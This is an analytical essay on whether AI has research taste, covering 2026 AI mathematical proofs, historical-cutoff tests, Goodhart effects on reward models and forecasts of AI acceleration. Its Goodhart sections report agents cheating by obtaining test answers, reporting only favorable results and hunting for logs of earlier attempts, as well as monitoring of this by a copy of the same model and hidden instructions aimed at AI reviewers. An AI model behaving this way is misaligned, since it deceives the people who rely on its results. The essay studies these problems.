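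Physics went through a change of paradigm after 1900. Physicists had believed that light was a wave in an invisible substance called the ether. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked in 1887 for tiny differences in light's travel time that the Earth's motion through the ether should have caused, and found none. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shorten by just enough to hide the effect. In 1905, Albert Einstein dropped the ether and assumed that the speed of light is the same for every observer in steady motion. The shortening then follows from how observers measure length and time.

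Lorentz's finished theory and Einstein's predicted the same results, so physicists could not choose between them by experiment. Supporters of the two theories also disagreed about what needed explaining. A supporter of the ether could complain that Einstein never said what makes a moving object shrink, but Einstein's view was that there was no such mechanism to find.

Kuhn thought this was typical. Each paradigm includes standards for which problems matter and what counts as solving them, so its supporters argue partly in a circle. A new paradigm also tends to start with few successes. Copernicus's astronomy, for example, was at first hardly more accurate than the system it replaced, and its early supporters were betting on what it would explain later. Kuhn didn't consider the choice between paradigms arbitrary. He later listed values that scientists share, including accuracy, simplicity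 and fruitfulness, but two scientists can weigh them differently, and fruitfulness takes years to show.

### Solving, inventing and posing

People arguing about AI's originality often confuse three achievements: solving a problem someone else posed, inventing a new method for solving it, and posing a new kind of problem.

The Riemann hypothesis shows how different solving a problem can be from posing one. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann suggested that certain solutions of an equation connected with prime numbers all lie on one line. He wrote that he had put the proof aside after "some fleeting vain attempts" because he did not need it for his immediate purpose. Number theorists then worked on it for more than 160 years. In November 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's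 models to prove a more general version, with 17.4 million lines of computer-checked proof. The models solved a problem that Riemann had posed and Alpöge had chosen.

Posing a new kind of problem is the closest of the three to starting a paradigm, but a new method can start one too. Kuhn observed that students learn a paradigm largely by imitating solved examples. A striking proof can become such an example if enough people build on it, which nobody can know when it appears.

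### The case against

One argument is that training on past work ties a model to that work's assumptions. In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg imagine a language model trained on everything written up to Galileo's time. Most of those texts put the Earth at the center of the universe, so the model would too. Felin and Holweg argue that people can instead adopt a theory that most available evidence contradicts, then look for new evidence, as the Wright brothers did when many experts thought powered flight was impossible.

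This argument is strongest for models trained only to imitate text. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for an answer that contradicts most of its training text, if there is a way to check the answer.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AI to become capable of such discoveries but thinks today's systems are far from it. According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he thinks AI has to come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own, not just solve existing ones. He also complains that current AI has a "goldfish brain", because what it looks up during a session doesn't change the model and is gone afterward. This could be a serious obstacle, because new paradigms can take years to develop. Einstein needed about eight years to get from his first idea about gravity to general relativity, and a system that starts afresh each time can't develop a half-formed idea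 for that long unless it keeps detailed notes.

Another argument is that there have been too few paradigm changes to learn from. Even a generous list of the major ones includes perhaps a few dozen, fewer than the about 50 outcomes needed to distinguish a judge who is right 70% of the time from one who is guessing. The failed rivals are also less well documented than the winners, and the modern text used to train a model already records which won.

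*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small test in which a 20-billion-parameter model saw pairs of explanations and had to identify the one that reinterpreted the evidence. There were five pairs, two of them invented, and the model judged each 12 times. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether. Another explained crystals with a supposedly impossible symmetry as either a new form of matter or ordinary crystals grown together. The model was right 87% of the time when the descriptions used the real names and 48% of the time when they used neutral labels. Guessing would give 50%.

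Even the 48% is inflated, because the model still recognized relativity from its algebra and got that pair right every time. On the other four pairs, it was right in only 17 of 48 attempts. These results show that success on a famous episode may come from memory, but four questions put to one fairly small model are not enough to establish what the best systems can do.

Kuhn later wrote that a revolution can be small, affecting a community of perhaps fewer than 25 people. If AI systems can learn from thousands of these small revolutions, the shortage of famous cases matters less. But nobody seems to have collected the small ones for training, and many probably left little trace outside their own communities.

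The argument about rewards is harder to answer. Rewarding accurate predictions would not have favored Einstein's theory over Lorentz's. A reward model trained on experts' opinions would learn the standards of the existing paradigm, which a new paradigm would challenge. Developers could wait to see which framework proves fruitful, but that can take decades.

However, people face the same shortage of cases and rewards. Einstein had not practiced on earlier revolutions, and nobody scored his attempts. He presumably relied on more general abilities to abandon the ether, such as noticing that two accepted principles conflict and taking the conflict seriously. The lack of direct training therefore makes it hard to predict when AI will originate a paradigm, but it does not show that AI can't.

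### The case for

Optimists point out that much human novelty consists of recombining existing ideas. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Brian Uzzi and colleagues analyzed the pairs of journals cited together in 17.9 million papers. Papers with mostly conventional pairings and a few unusual ones were about twice as likely as others to be highly cited. Even relativity reused much of Lorentz's mathematics. A language model is trained on a far wider range of writing than any scientist has read, so it should have more material to combine.

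In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points. Quanta Magazine reported that the model brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, as saying that the model had not invented anything "fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true, an assumption that hindered the model less.

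Anthropic's argument from AI's track record also applies to originality. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt recalls that three years earlier AI systems could not reliably add two numbers, and that they had since gone from competition problems to major open questions. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) objects to critics who respond to each achievement by saying that the next one is what really matters.

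This record is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what AI will never do. It is weaker evidence that AI will pose new kinds of problems, because almost all the limits AI has passed were on tasks people had already defined. Those tasks had a reward, and the skeptics' main argument is that posing problems has none.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each item gets one of several colors and each rule links two items, so that the color of one determines the color of the other. If some coloring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying colors for one item and following the rules to color the rest. For puzzles in which no coloring obeys every rule, the conjecture is that, with enough colors,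 it is extremely hard even to tell a puzzle in which some coloring obeys 99% of the rules from one in which no coloring obeys more than 1%. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) calls the conjecture an iconic question in the study of how hard problems are.

Proofs in this area often replace each color with a long, redundant string called a code, so that a test can detect inconsistencies by reading only a few symbols. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read the AI's paper on the night of its release. In messages published in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she called its code "completely new" and "bizarre". She also found the paper horribly written and suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist.

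Her verdict is the best evidence so far that AI can invent a method. She knew the alternatives well and had no obvious reason to overpraise a system that had just reached her own goal. Her verdict was a first reaction, and experts may find precedents for the code, but the proof goes well beyond what Bubeck described in May. In TasteVal, by contrast, neither the models nor the human experts invented a new component.

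TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the model did not choose them itself. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Because this was so little computing, the model could try every problem, and nobody had to judge which ones were ready to be solved. OpenAI published results on about 9% of them. Large-scale search thus replaced one part of problem selection, but only because mathematicians had spent decades writing down questions worth answering.

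A result can be very important even if its method is not very original. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) discusses another paper from the release, which proved a result that is a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. That math paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

The invariant subspace problem is whether every transformation of a certain kind, acting on a space with infinitely many dimensions, keeps all the points of some smaller part of the space within that part. An internal version of Claude found a counterexample on November 14. Some experts had expected the opposite answer. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes a supposed proof of that answer in 2013, which its authors withdrew, and another in 2023. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's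 audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) confirmed Claude's formal proof with three separate checking programs.

Claude's method was partly new. Nine days before finding the proof, Claude read a construction from an October result by OpenAI on an easier version of the problem. That construction keeps the transformation's building blocks separate, while Claude linked copies of one block through small disturbances. Claude's proof built on the easier result, which also came from AI.

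In late November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, the problem of finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. It runs in time proportional to the size of the network. Earlier algorithms either relied on random choices to achieve this or came extremely close without them. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three researchers wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas and that they had verified and simplified them. The model therefore contributed the method as well as the answer, though the researchers didn't say in that statement how far the ideas depart from earlier algorithms.

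| Result | Who posed the problem | Solved a posed problem | Invented a method | Posed a new kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games proof | Subhash Khot, in 2002 | Yes | Yes, a new code | No |
| Invariant subspace counterexample | Mathematicians, decades ago | Yes | Partly, by altering a recent construction | No |
| Minimum spanning tree algorithm | Computer scientists, decades ago | Yes | Probably | No |

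The last column is weak evidence that AI cannot pose problems, because people chose these targets. Famous questions with precise statements make more impressive demonstrations than new questions, which people might take years to appreciate.

Another November result suggests that strong problem-solving can sometimes make a new framework unnecessary. On the same day, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that no small arithmetic circuit can compute the permanent, a function of a table of numbers. Ketan Mulmuley had founded a research program, geometric complexity theory, to answer a closely related question. Aaronson notes that the two proofs also settle that question without using the program, and that both end with diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". Still, a research program also produces questions and connections that a direct proof does not.

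Mathematicians disagree about whether choosing research directions will remain human work. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want the profession to concentrate on understanding, judgment and vision. Litt starts from the premise that AI will soon be better than people at most or all aspects of mathematics, which could include those three.

### Tests with a historical cutoff

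As a direct test, Hassabis has proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (*DeepMind CEO*, The Asia Business Daily). *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes asking whether AI can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. Such a test avoids the problem of finding a reward, because we already know which theory succeeded. No system seems to have passed it yet.

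Telling a modern model to forget what it knows isn't enough. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that models prompted to write as if they lived in 1914 were unconvincing. Some outputs even mentioned that a fact was not yet known in 1914. The most reliable remedy is to train only on text from the period, though later knowledge can still slip in, for instance through a modern introduction to an old book. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by measuring how well a model predicts descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The historical models found events after their cutoffs harder to predict, as expected of models without later knowledge.

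A strict cutoff also leaves much less text to learn from. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes a model that Michael Hla trained on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text to see whether it could work out quantum mechanics. The model has 3.3 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as Tong and colleagues' citation judge. A model that small would struggle with physics even if it were trained on modern textbooks, so its failures would be weak evidence about whether AI can originate paradigms.

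The training cutoff date also matters, because by the end of 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects, and had predicted that gravity bends light. A system trained on those papers would start with the problem already posed. Deriving general relativity would still be an extraordinary feat of solving and inventing, but it wouldn't show that the system could have posed the problem itself. Testing that would require a cutoff before 1907, and the examiners could not ask for a new theory of gravity. They would also need a way to credit a good theory that differed from Einstein's.

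Some researchers disguise the discovery instead of restricting the training data. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without the field's usual terms and ask models to reconstruct the solutions. But models may still recognize a discovery when the names are removed, as the example of relativity's algebra shows, and each puzzle gives them the question instead of requiring them to find it.

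Testing agents in invented worlds avoids the problem of memory, because no book describes those worlds. The British research agency ARIA (2026) built the Albert Benchmark, in which agents experiment in simulated worlds to discover the hidden rules. Designers can make as many worlds as they need, which also helps with the shortage of cases. In early runs, some agents looked for logs of previous attempts instead of experimenting, so the designers had to block this. The agents still know from the start that there are rules to find, whereas Einstein first had to decide that the ether was not worth looking for.

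## What happens when automated research optimizes a proxy for value

Nobody can directly measure the value of a research project before choosing it, so an AI system that selects its own research needs a proxy, such as expected citations, a review score or a benchmark score. The Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing a proxy breaks its link to value. Human scientists face this problem too, but an automated system can optimize much harder because it can compare thousands of candidate projects or train on the proxy directly.

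### How selection favors error

The simplest model of the effect treats the proxy as value plus an independent error. If both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, then:

expected value = proxy score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

Suppose both variances are 1, so that on average half of an idea's score is error. The top-scoring idea out of 10 then has an average score of 2.18 and an average value of 1.09. For the top-scoring idea out of 1,000, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. Choosing from more ideas still helps, but the gap between score and value grows.

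The result is much worse if a few errors are enormous. Suppose that one idea in 1,000 has a flaw that inflates its score, such as a bug that leaks the test answers. Suppose also that these errors are so large, and vary so much in size, that the idea with the largest one always wins. The winner's value is then that of an average idea, which is zero. The chance that none of N ideas has such a flaw is 0.999^N, which gives these results:

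| Ideas | Chance of at least one flawed idea | Value of the pick if no ideas are flawed | Value of the pick if one in 1,000 is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With 10,000 ideas, the system does no better than picking at random, although its winning scores are higher than ever.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. If the proxy's error is heavy-tailed and value is sufficiently less heavy-tailed, then as the threshold for selecting ideas rises, the average value of the selected ideas falls back to the average for all ideas. If extreme errors are rare enough and unrelated to value, the average value of the selected ideas keeps growing with the threshold.

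The value of research is heavy-tailed too, which makes the theorem less worrying here. An extreme score can come from a breakthrough or a bug, and the outcome depends on which is more common among the highest scores. Kwa and colleagues also examined two fairly small reward models and found no clear sign of heavy-tailed scores. They warned that future rewards could differ, and that real errors are probably not independent of value.

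### Reward models under pressure

To observe the effect, researchers need to know the true value of every output, which would normally take a vast number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They used it to compare pairs of answers to ordinary requests, then trained smaller proxy models on the results. Finally, they optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and scored those answers with the gold model.

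The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. When they picked the answer with the highest proxy score out of n, the results fitted this formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

The variable d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the language model's usual ones. It grows slowly with n, from 2.4 for 1,000 answers to 3.2 for 60,000. The constant α reflects the early benefit of optimization, and β reflects the later harm. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000.

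Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because more selection always helps under that model. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. A judge trained on published papers could make a similar mistake. It could learn that ambitious claims attract citations, then favor ideas more ambitious than any in those papers.

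Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the problem, but data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain:

greatest gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the amount of optimization, equal to d² in Gao and colleagues' formula. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization gains nothing, so the sensible amount of optimization also grows only with the logarithm of the data. Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the limit by about 40%.

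Aouad and colleagues tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy model, a fit using the square root of log M explained 99% of the variation in the best gain achieved, while a linear fit in M explained 57%. Log M without the square root fit almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but returns diminish quickly in either case. Both studies used answers to general requests and a model in place of people, so they can't show how soon a judge of research ideas would start to mislead.

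### Citations, review scores and benchmarks

Authors can raise their citation counts without doing better research by citing their own work, agreeing to cite one another, or moving to a crowded subject. Journals also inflate their counts, and Clarivate, which publishes the journal impact factor, has excluded some from its rankings for citing themselves excessively or trading citations with other journals.

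Automation would make this easier. A laboratory whose agents write 1,000 papers a year with 30 references each produces 30,000 citations. If a third of them go to the laboratory's own papers, each paper gets 10 on average before anyone outside has read it. That is more than the gap of 8 that could decide a pair in Tong and colleagues' training data. The agents might cite one another this often without intending to raise their citation counts, because they work on similar things.

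*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that a single AI rewrite of a paper, changing only the writing, is enough to raise the scores AI reviewers give it. The rewrite needs no hidden instructions and breaks no current conference policy, because authors may use AI to improve their prose. *BadScientist* (2025) mentions reports of real preprints containing hidden instructions to AI reviewers, which most conferences forbid.

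A clearer paper is more useful to readers, so a reviewer can reasonably score it somewhat higher. But an agent trained on review scores would learn, without being taught to, to polish its writing whenever that was easier than improving the research.

Benchmark scores can rise because answers leaked, as in the Swahili project, or by luck, as when the models in InnovationEval repeated training runs until one scored higher. A method can also improve what the benchmark measures by making something unmeasured worse.

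Agents sometimes cheat outright. Anthropic looked for cheating in its study of agents that train other models to behave better. The company had recently learned that Claude can cheat by obtaining test answers and by reporting only favorable results. Claude Opus 4.8 searched about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39, or 2.4%.

That averages about four transcripts for each of the ten problems. Even a rate this low matters when a system keeps only the highest-scoring method, because one successful cheat can outscore every honest attempt. However, the 39 were attempts that may not have succeeded, and the agents' best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen, so cheating is unlikely to explain the main results.

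Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the search caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's written reasoning still tends to reveal such attempts. Anthropic warns that future models' reasoning may not. The monitor and the agents were also all copies of Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have shared the agents' blind spots.

### Famous problems as a proxy for understanding

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, September 11, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. The medalists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight.

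The medallists argue that a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies now use the problems as benchmarks and often rush to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or crediting earlier work. The medallists fear that mass-produced answers could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

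If they are right, the damage could extend to research taste. The declaration points out that years of training have also taught people to formulate new questions. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know, so asking only for answers is not enough, even for someone who just wants to use them.

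In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn a great deal from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and instead discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which later helped him understand polynomials. But he rejects the claim that understanding is everyone's main goal. Some mathematicians value understanding mostly because it helps them solve problems, and he doesn't think they are wrong to do so.

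This is a disagreement about what mathematics is for, and no experiment can settle it. For someone who mainly wants to know whether a conjecture is true, a correct proof is the goal itself, so the Goodhart effect does not arise. The signatories think a proof's value depends on what people learn from it, which can take time to judge.

The proxy also predates AI. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), the researcher M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that departments already count papers and citations. He thinks it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. His criticism of the institutions is fair, but it gives no reason to think faster production will do less harm.

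### Remedies and their costs

A held-out test is one that the system cannot see or optimize against. It exposes errors that are specific to the original test, but not errors that both tests share. In the example with equal variances, suppose that half the variance of the error comes from shared flaws. The top scorer of 1,000 ideas on the first test then averages 4.58 on that test, 3.44 on the held-out test and 2.29 in value, so the held-out test removes only half of the exaggeration.

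Anthropic's agents passed several such checks. Their methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used in the search. But Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new for any benchmark to exist, and that it checked only a limited set of abilities for damage. Held-out tests also take effort to build and become less reliable with repeated use, because a laboratory that keeps choosing methods by their held-out scores is optimizing those scores too.

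Using several judges helps to the extent that their errors differ. If five judges share half of their error variance, as the two tests did, selecting by their average raises the winner's value from 2.29 to 2.56. No number of similar judges could raise it above 2.65, while a perfect judge would reach 3.24. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an automated reviewer that combines five independent reviews of each paper. All five come from the same model, so combining them should reduce random variation much more than the model's biases. Judges with different training would probably help more than extra copies of the same model, but they could still share a preference for polished writing.

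To address the errors that appear when a system moves away from its training data, developers collect human ratings of its latest output, retrain the reward model and continue. Lin and colleagues kept their predictor useful in a similar way, using new experimental results. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. Retraining does not remove the ordinary error that makes high scores exaggerate value.

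Each round also takes experts' time, and experts in TASTE hardly agreed about research proposals before discussing them. Even unlimited ratings would not correct mistakes that the raters share. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. A research agent could similarly learn to write proposals that look sound to experts who never see the project carried out.

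The remaining remedy is to optimize less. In the table above, it is best to stop somewhere between 100 and 200 ideas, but a laboratory would have to know how common the flaws are to find that number. Developers often penalize a model for moving away from its original behavior. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked much like stopping early and did not improve the best gold score available at a given distance from the original model.

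Such a penalty can also miss rare, extreme scoring errors. Suppose a model originally produces an output with a mistaken score of 10,000 once in a million attempts, and training raises this to once in a thousand. The average score rises by about 10, but K, the usual measure of distance from the original model, rises by only 0.006, compared with 1.4 for picking the best of ten ordinary outputs. Kwa and colleagues note that capping the score prevents this. In research, however, a cap could give a breakthrough the same score as a merely good result, so the system would get no extra reward for the breakthrough.

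## What research taste does to forecasts of AI acceleration

Some forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on a numerical estimate of research taste. As *TastyBench* notes, the 2025 forecast AI 2027 claimed that progress would hit sharply diminishing returns unless experiments were chosen better, because hardware is limited and experiments take time.

### Taste as a multiplier

Taste plays an especially large role in the AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in December 2025. In the model's three stages, AI first takes over a leading company's coding, then matches the taste of the best human researcher, then improves until it reaches superintelligence. Superintelligence here means that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, AI's lead over the best people is twice the best people's lead over the median professional.

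The speed of research depends on:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is how much experimental work the company does with its coders and chips. Taste is how much progress each experiment brings, and the median researcher has a taste of 1. A researcher with a taste of 2 learns as much from 50 experiments as the median researcher does from 100.

The forecasters originally gave the top researcher, at the 99.9th percentile, a taste value of 3.7, and now use about 4. That number is mostly a judgment, but the spread of Q among the physicists Sinatra and colleagues studied implies about 4.1. Q covers more than taste, so 4 looks high if AI researchers resemble physicists.

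The model also assumes that AI's research taste improves with effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Each doubling of effective compute multiplies taste by the same factor, even well beyond the human range. An AI system nine standard deviations above the median researcher would get about 45 times as much from each experiment, though nobody has evidence that such research is possible.

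### When taste alone makes progress accelerate

Suppose that AI does all the research, and the company gets no more chips and no further improvement in coding. Only taste still improves. In the model, software efficiency S then grows at a rate proportional to:

S^(m − β)

Here m is how many times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Better taste speeds up research, while harder problems slow it down. If m > β, taste wins and growth accelerates, which the forecasters call a taste-only singularity. Each doubling of taste takes the following fraction of the time that the previous one took:

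2^(β/m − 1)

The model's central estimates in December 2025 were m = 0.248 and β = 0.315, just short of a singularity. The table compares them with a case in which taste grows about 1.7 times as fast, assuming that the first doubling takes a year:

| | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.248, β = 0.315 | 12 months | 14.5 months | 17.5 months | 21.0 months |
| m = 0.43, β = 0.315 | 12 months | 10.0 months | 8.3 months | 6.9 months |

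In the second case, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than six years, which is why it is called a "singularity". The model limits how good AI can get, which prevents this. Progress can also be fast without a singularity, because the full model includes a growing supply of chips.

The central estimates hide a lot of uncertainty. In 38% of the original simulations, m was larger than β.

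### Substituting TasteVal's rate

Before TasteVal, forecasters had to rely on judgment to estimate how fast AI's research taste would improve. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how fast the compute multiplier rises with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score of general capability. The AI Futures Model treats each ECI point as a fixed percentage increase in effective compute, so forecasters can use the measured rate in place of the assumed one.

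Jaffe and Sherburn used the estimates of one of the model's developers, Daniel Kokotajlo, and ran 10,000 simulations:

| | Kokotajlo's estimates | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points per doubling of taste | about 8 | 4.6 |
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |

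Changing this one parameter therefore moves the median by more than a year and a half. However, the 95% confidence interval for the measured rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes the 8 that Kokotajlo assumed. TasteVal is good evidence that taste has been improving quickly, but only weak evidence that it has been improving faster than he thought.

The new dates also depend on the recent trend continuing. Until December 2025, the compute multiplier doubled only every 15.7 points, about half the speed Kokotajlo assumed. Jaffe and Sherburn call their results naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

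The forecasters themselves changed their estimates much less. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, revised the forecasting model in August after seeing early results from TasteVal, whose design they had supported. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste grows by about 10%, from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. Kokotajlo kept his at 3, whereas the substitution raises it by about 74%. The August version also added the time needed to retrain an AI model before it can benefit from new algorithms, which made the later stages somewhat slower.

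### If problem selection improves more slowly

TasteVal measures experimental taste, but the AI Futures Model takes a number for research taste as a whole. Jaffe and Sherburn assume that problem selection improves at the same rate as experimental taste, and warn that if it improves more slowly, their results are upper bounds.

How much this matters depends on how the two skills combine. Suppose first that they multiply, so progress equals the value of the chosen problem times the efficiency of the experiments. If AI remains half as good as people at choosing problems while its experimental taste keeps doubling, overall progress per experiment doubles just as often. Poor problem selection always halves that progress, and one more doubling of experimental taste makes up the difference. That doubling takes 4.6 ECI points, or under four months at the 15 points a year that Lifland and colleagues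 use as the current pace.

Now suppose that overall taste is the geometric mean of the two skills, so each doubling of experimental taste alone raises it by only about 41%:

| ECI points per doubling of experimental taste | ECI points per doubling of problem selection | ECI points per doubling of overall taste |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 4.6 | 15.7 | 7.1 |
| 4.6 | No improvement | 9.2 |

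In the last row, overall taste grows more slowly than Kokotajlo assumed, so the substitution would make superintelligence arrive later instead of earlier. In the middle row, which uses the old TasteVal rate for problem selection, the change almost disappears.

The first assumption is reasonable for a company that already knows what it wants, such as cheaper training, and has plenty of worthwhile ways to get it. The second is more realistic if most of the value lies in a few problems that AI overlooks. Nobody has measured how much problem selection improves per ECI point. METR has graded evaluations that models designed, but grades such as "borderline above the bar" can't be used to calculate a doubling time. The assumption that the rates are equal is therefore a guess, and it could affect whether TasteVal's result changes the forecast at all.

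### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress could accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and that research produces better algorithms. In their main calculation, the acceleration sustains itself if:

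return to research × research effort gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at about 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, since a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 ECI points. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7, so to reach that threshold, adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

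The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. This gives:

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09 per ECI point

Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, so the true average may be well below 0.09.

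A recent rise may not show up in an average over 16 points. Lifland and colleagues report that in Anthropic's surveys, the coding speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. If capability rose by 8 points in that period, the gain was ln(4/1.25)/8 ≈ 0.145 per point, almost at the threshold. But the survey figures are probably too high, and research output rises proportionally less than coding speed. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the figure to be increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

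### What adding taste changes

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a lack of taste is one reason why human labor could remain a bottleneck, but they leave a proper treatment of taste to future work. Jaffe and Sherburn add it as a second benefit of more capable AI. Better AI researchers do more work with the computing power they run on, and better taste also makes each experiment more productive. A doubling every 4.6 points equals ln(2)/4.6 ≈ 0.151 per point, so the total is:

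gain per ECI point = (share of spending on experiments × 0.151) + (share on running AI researchers × γ)

Here γ measures how much more research an AI system does with the same computing power when its score rises by one point. Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. With γ = 0.25 and a threshold of 0.154, two ways of dividing the budget give:

| People | Experiments | AI researchers | Gain without taste | Gain with taste |
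|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.201 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.083 | 0.134 |

Taste determines whether the fully automated company passes the threshold. Jaffe and Sherburn find that the company passes it whenever γ is above about 0.21, for almost any division of the budget.

In this example, taste isn't enough if a third of the spending still goes to people. Jaffe and Sherburn find that no value of γ in the estimated range is enough once experiments take more than about 30% of the total. Real companies may well have been in that position. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models, and that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. But the division is changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding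 had grown 100-fold in six months.

The calculation could count taste twice, because some of the benefit in γ may already come from AI researchers choosing better experiments. It is also sensitive to the uncertainty in TasteVal's estimate. At the slow end of the interval, 8.8 points per doubling, the fully automated company's total falls from 0.201 to 0.164, barely above the threshold.

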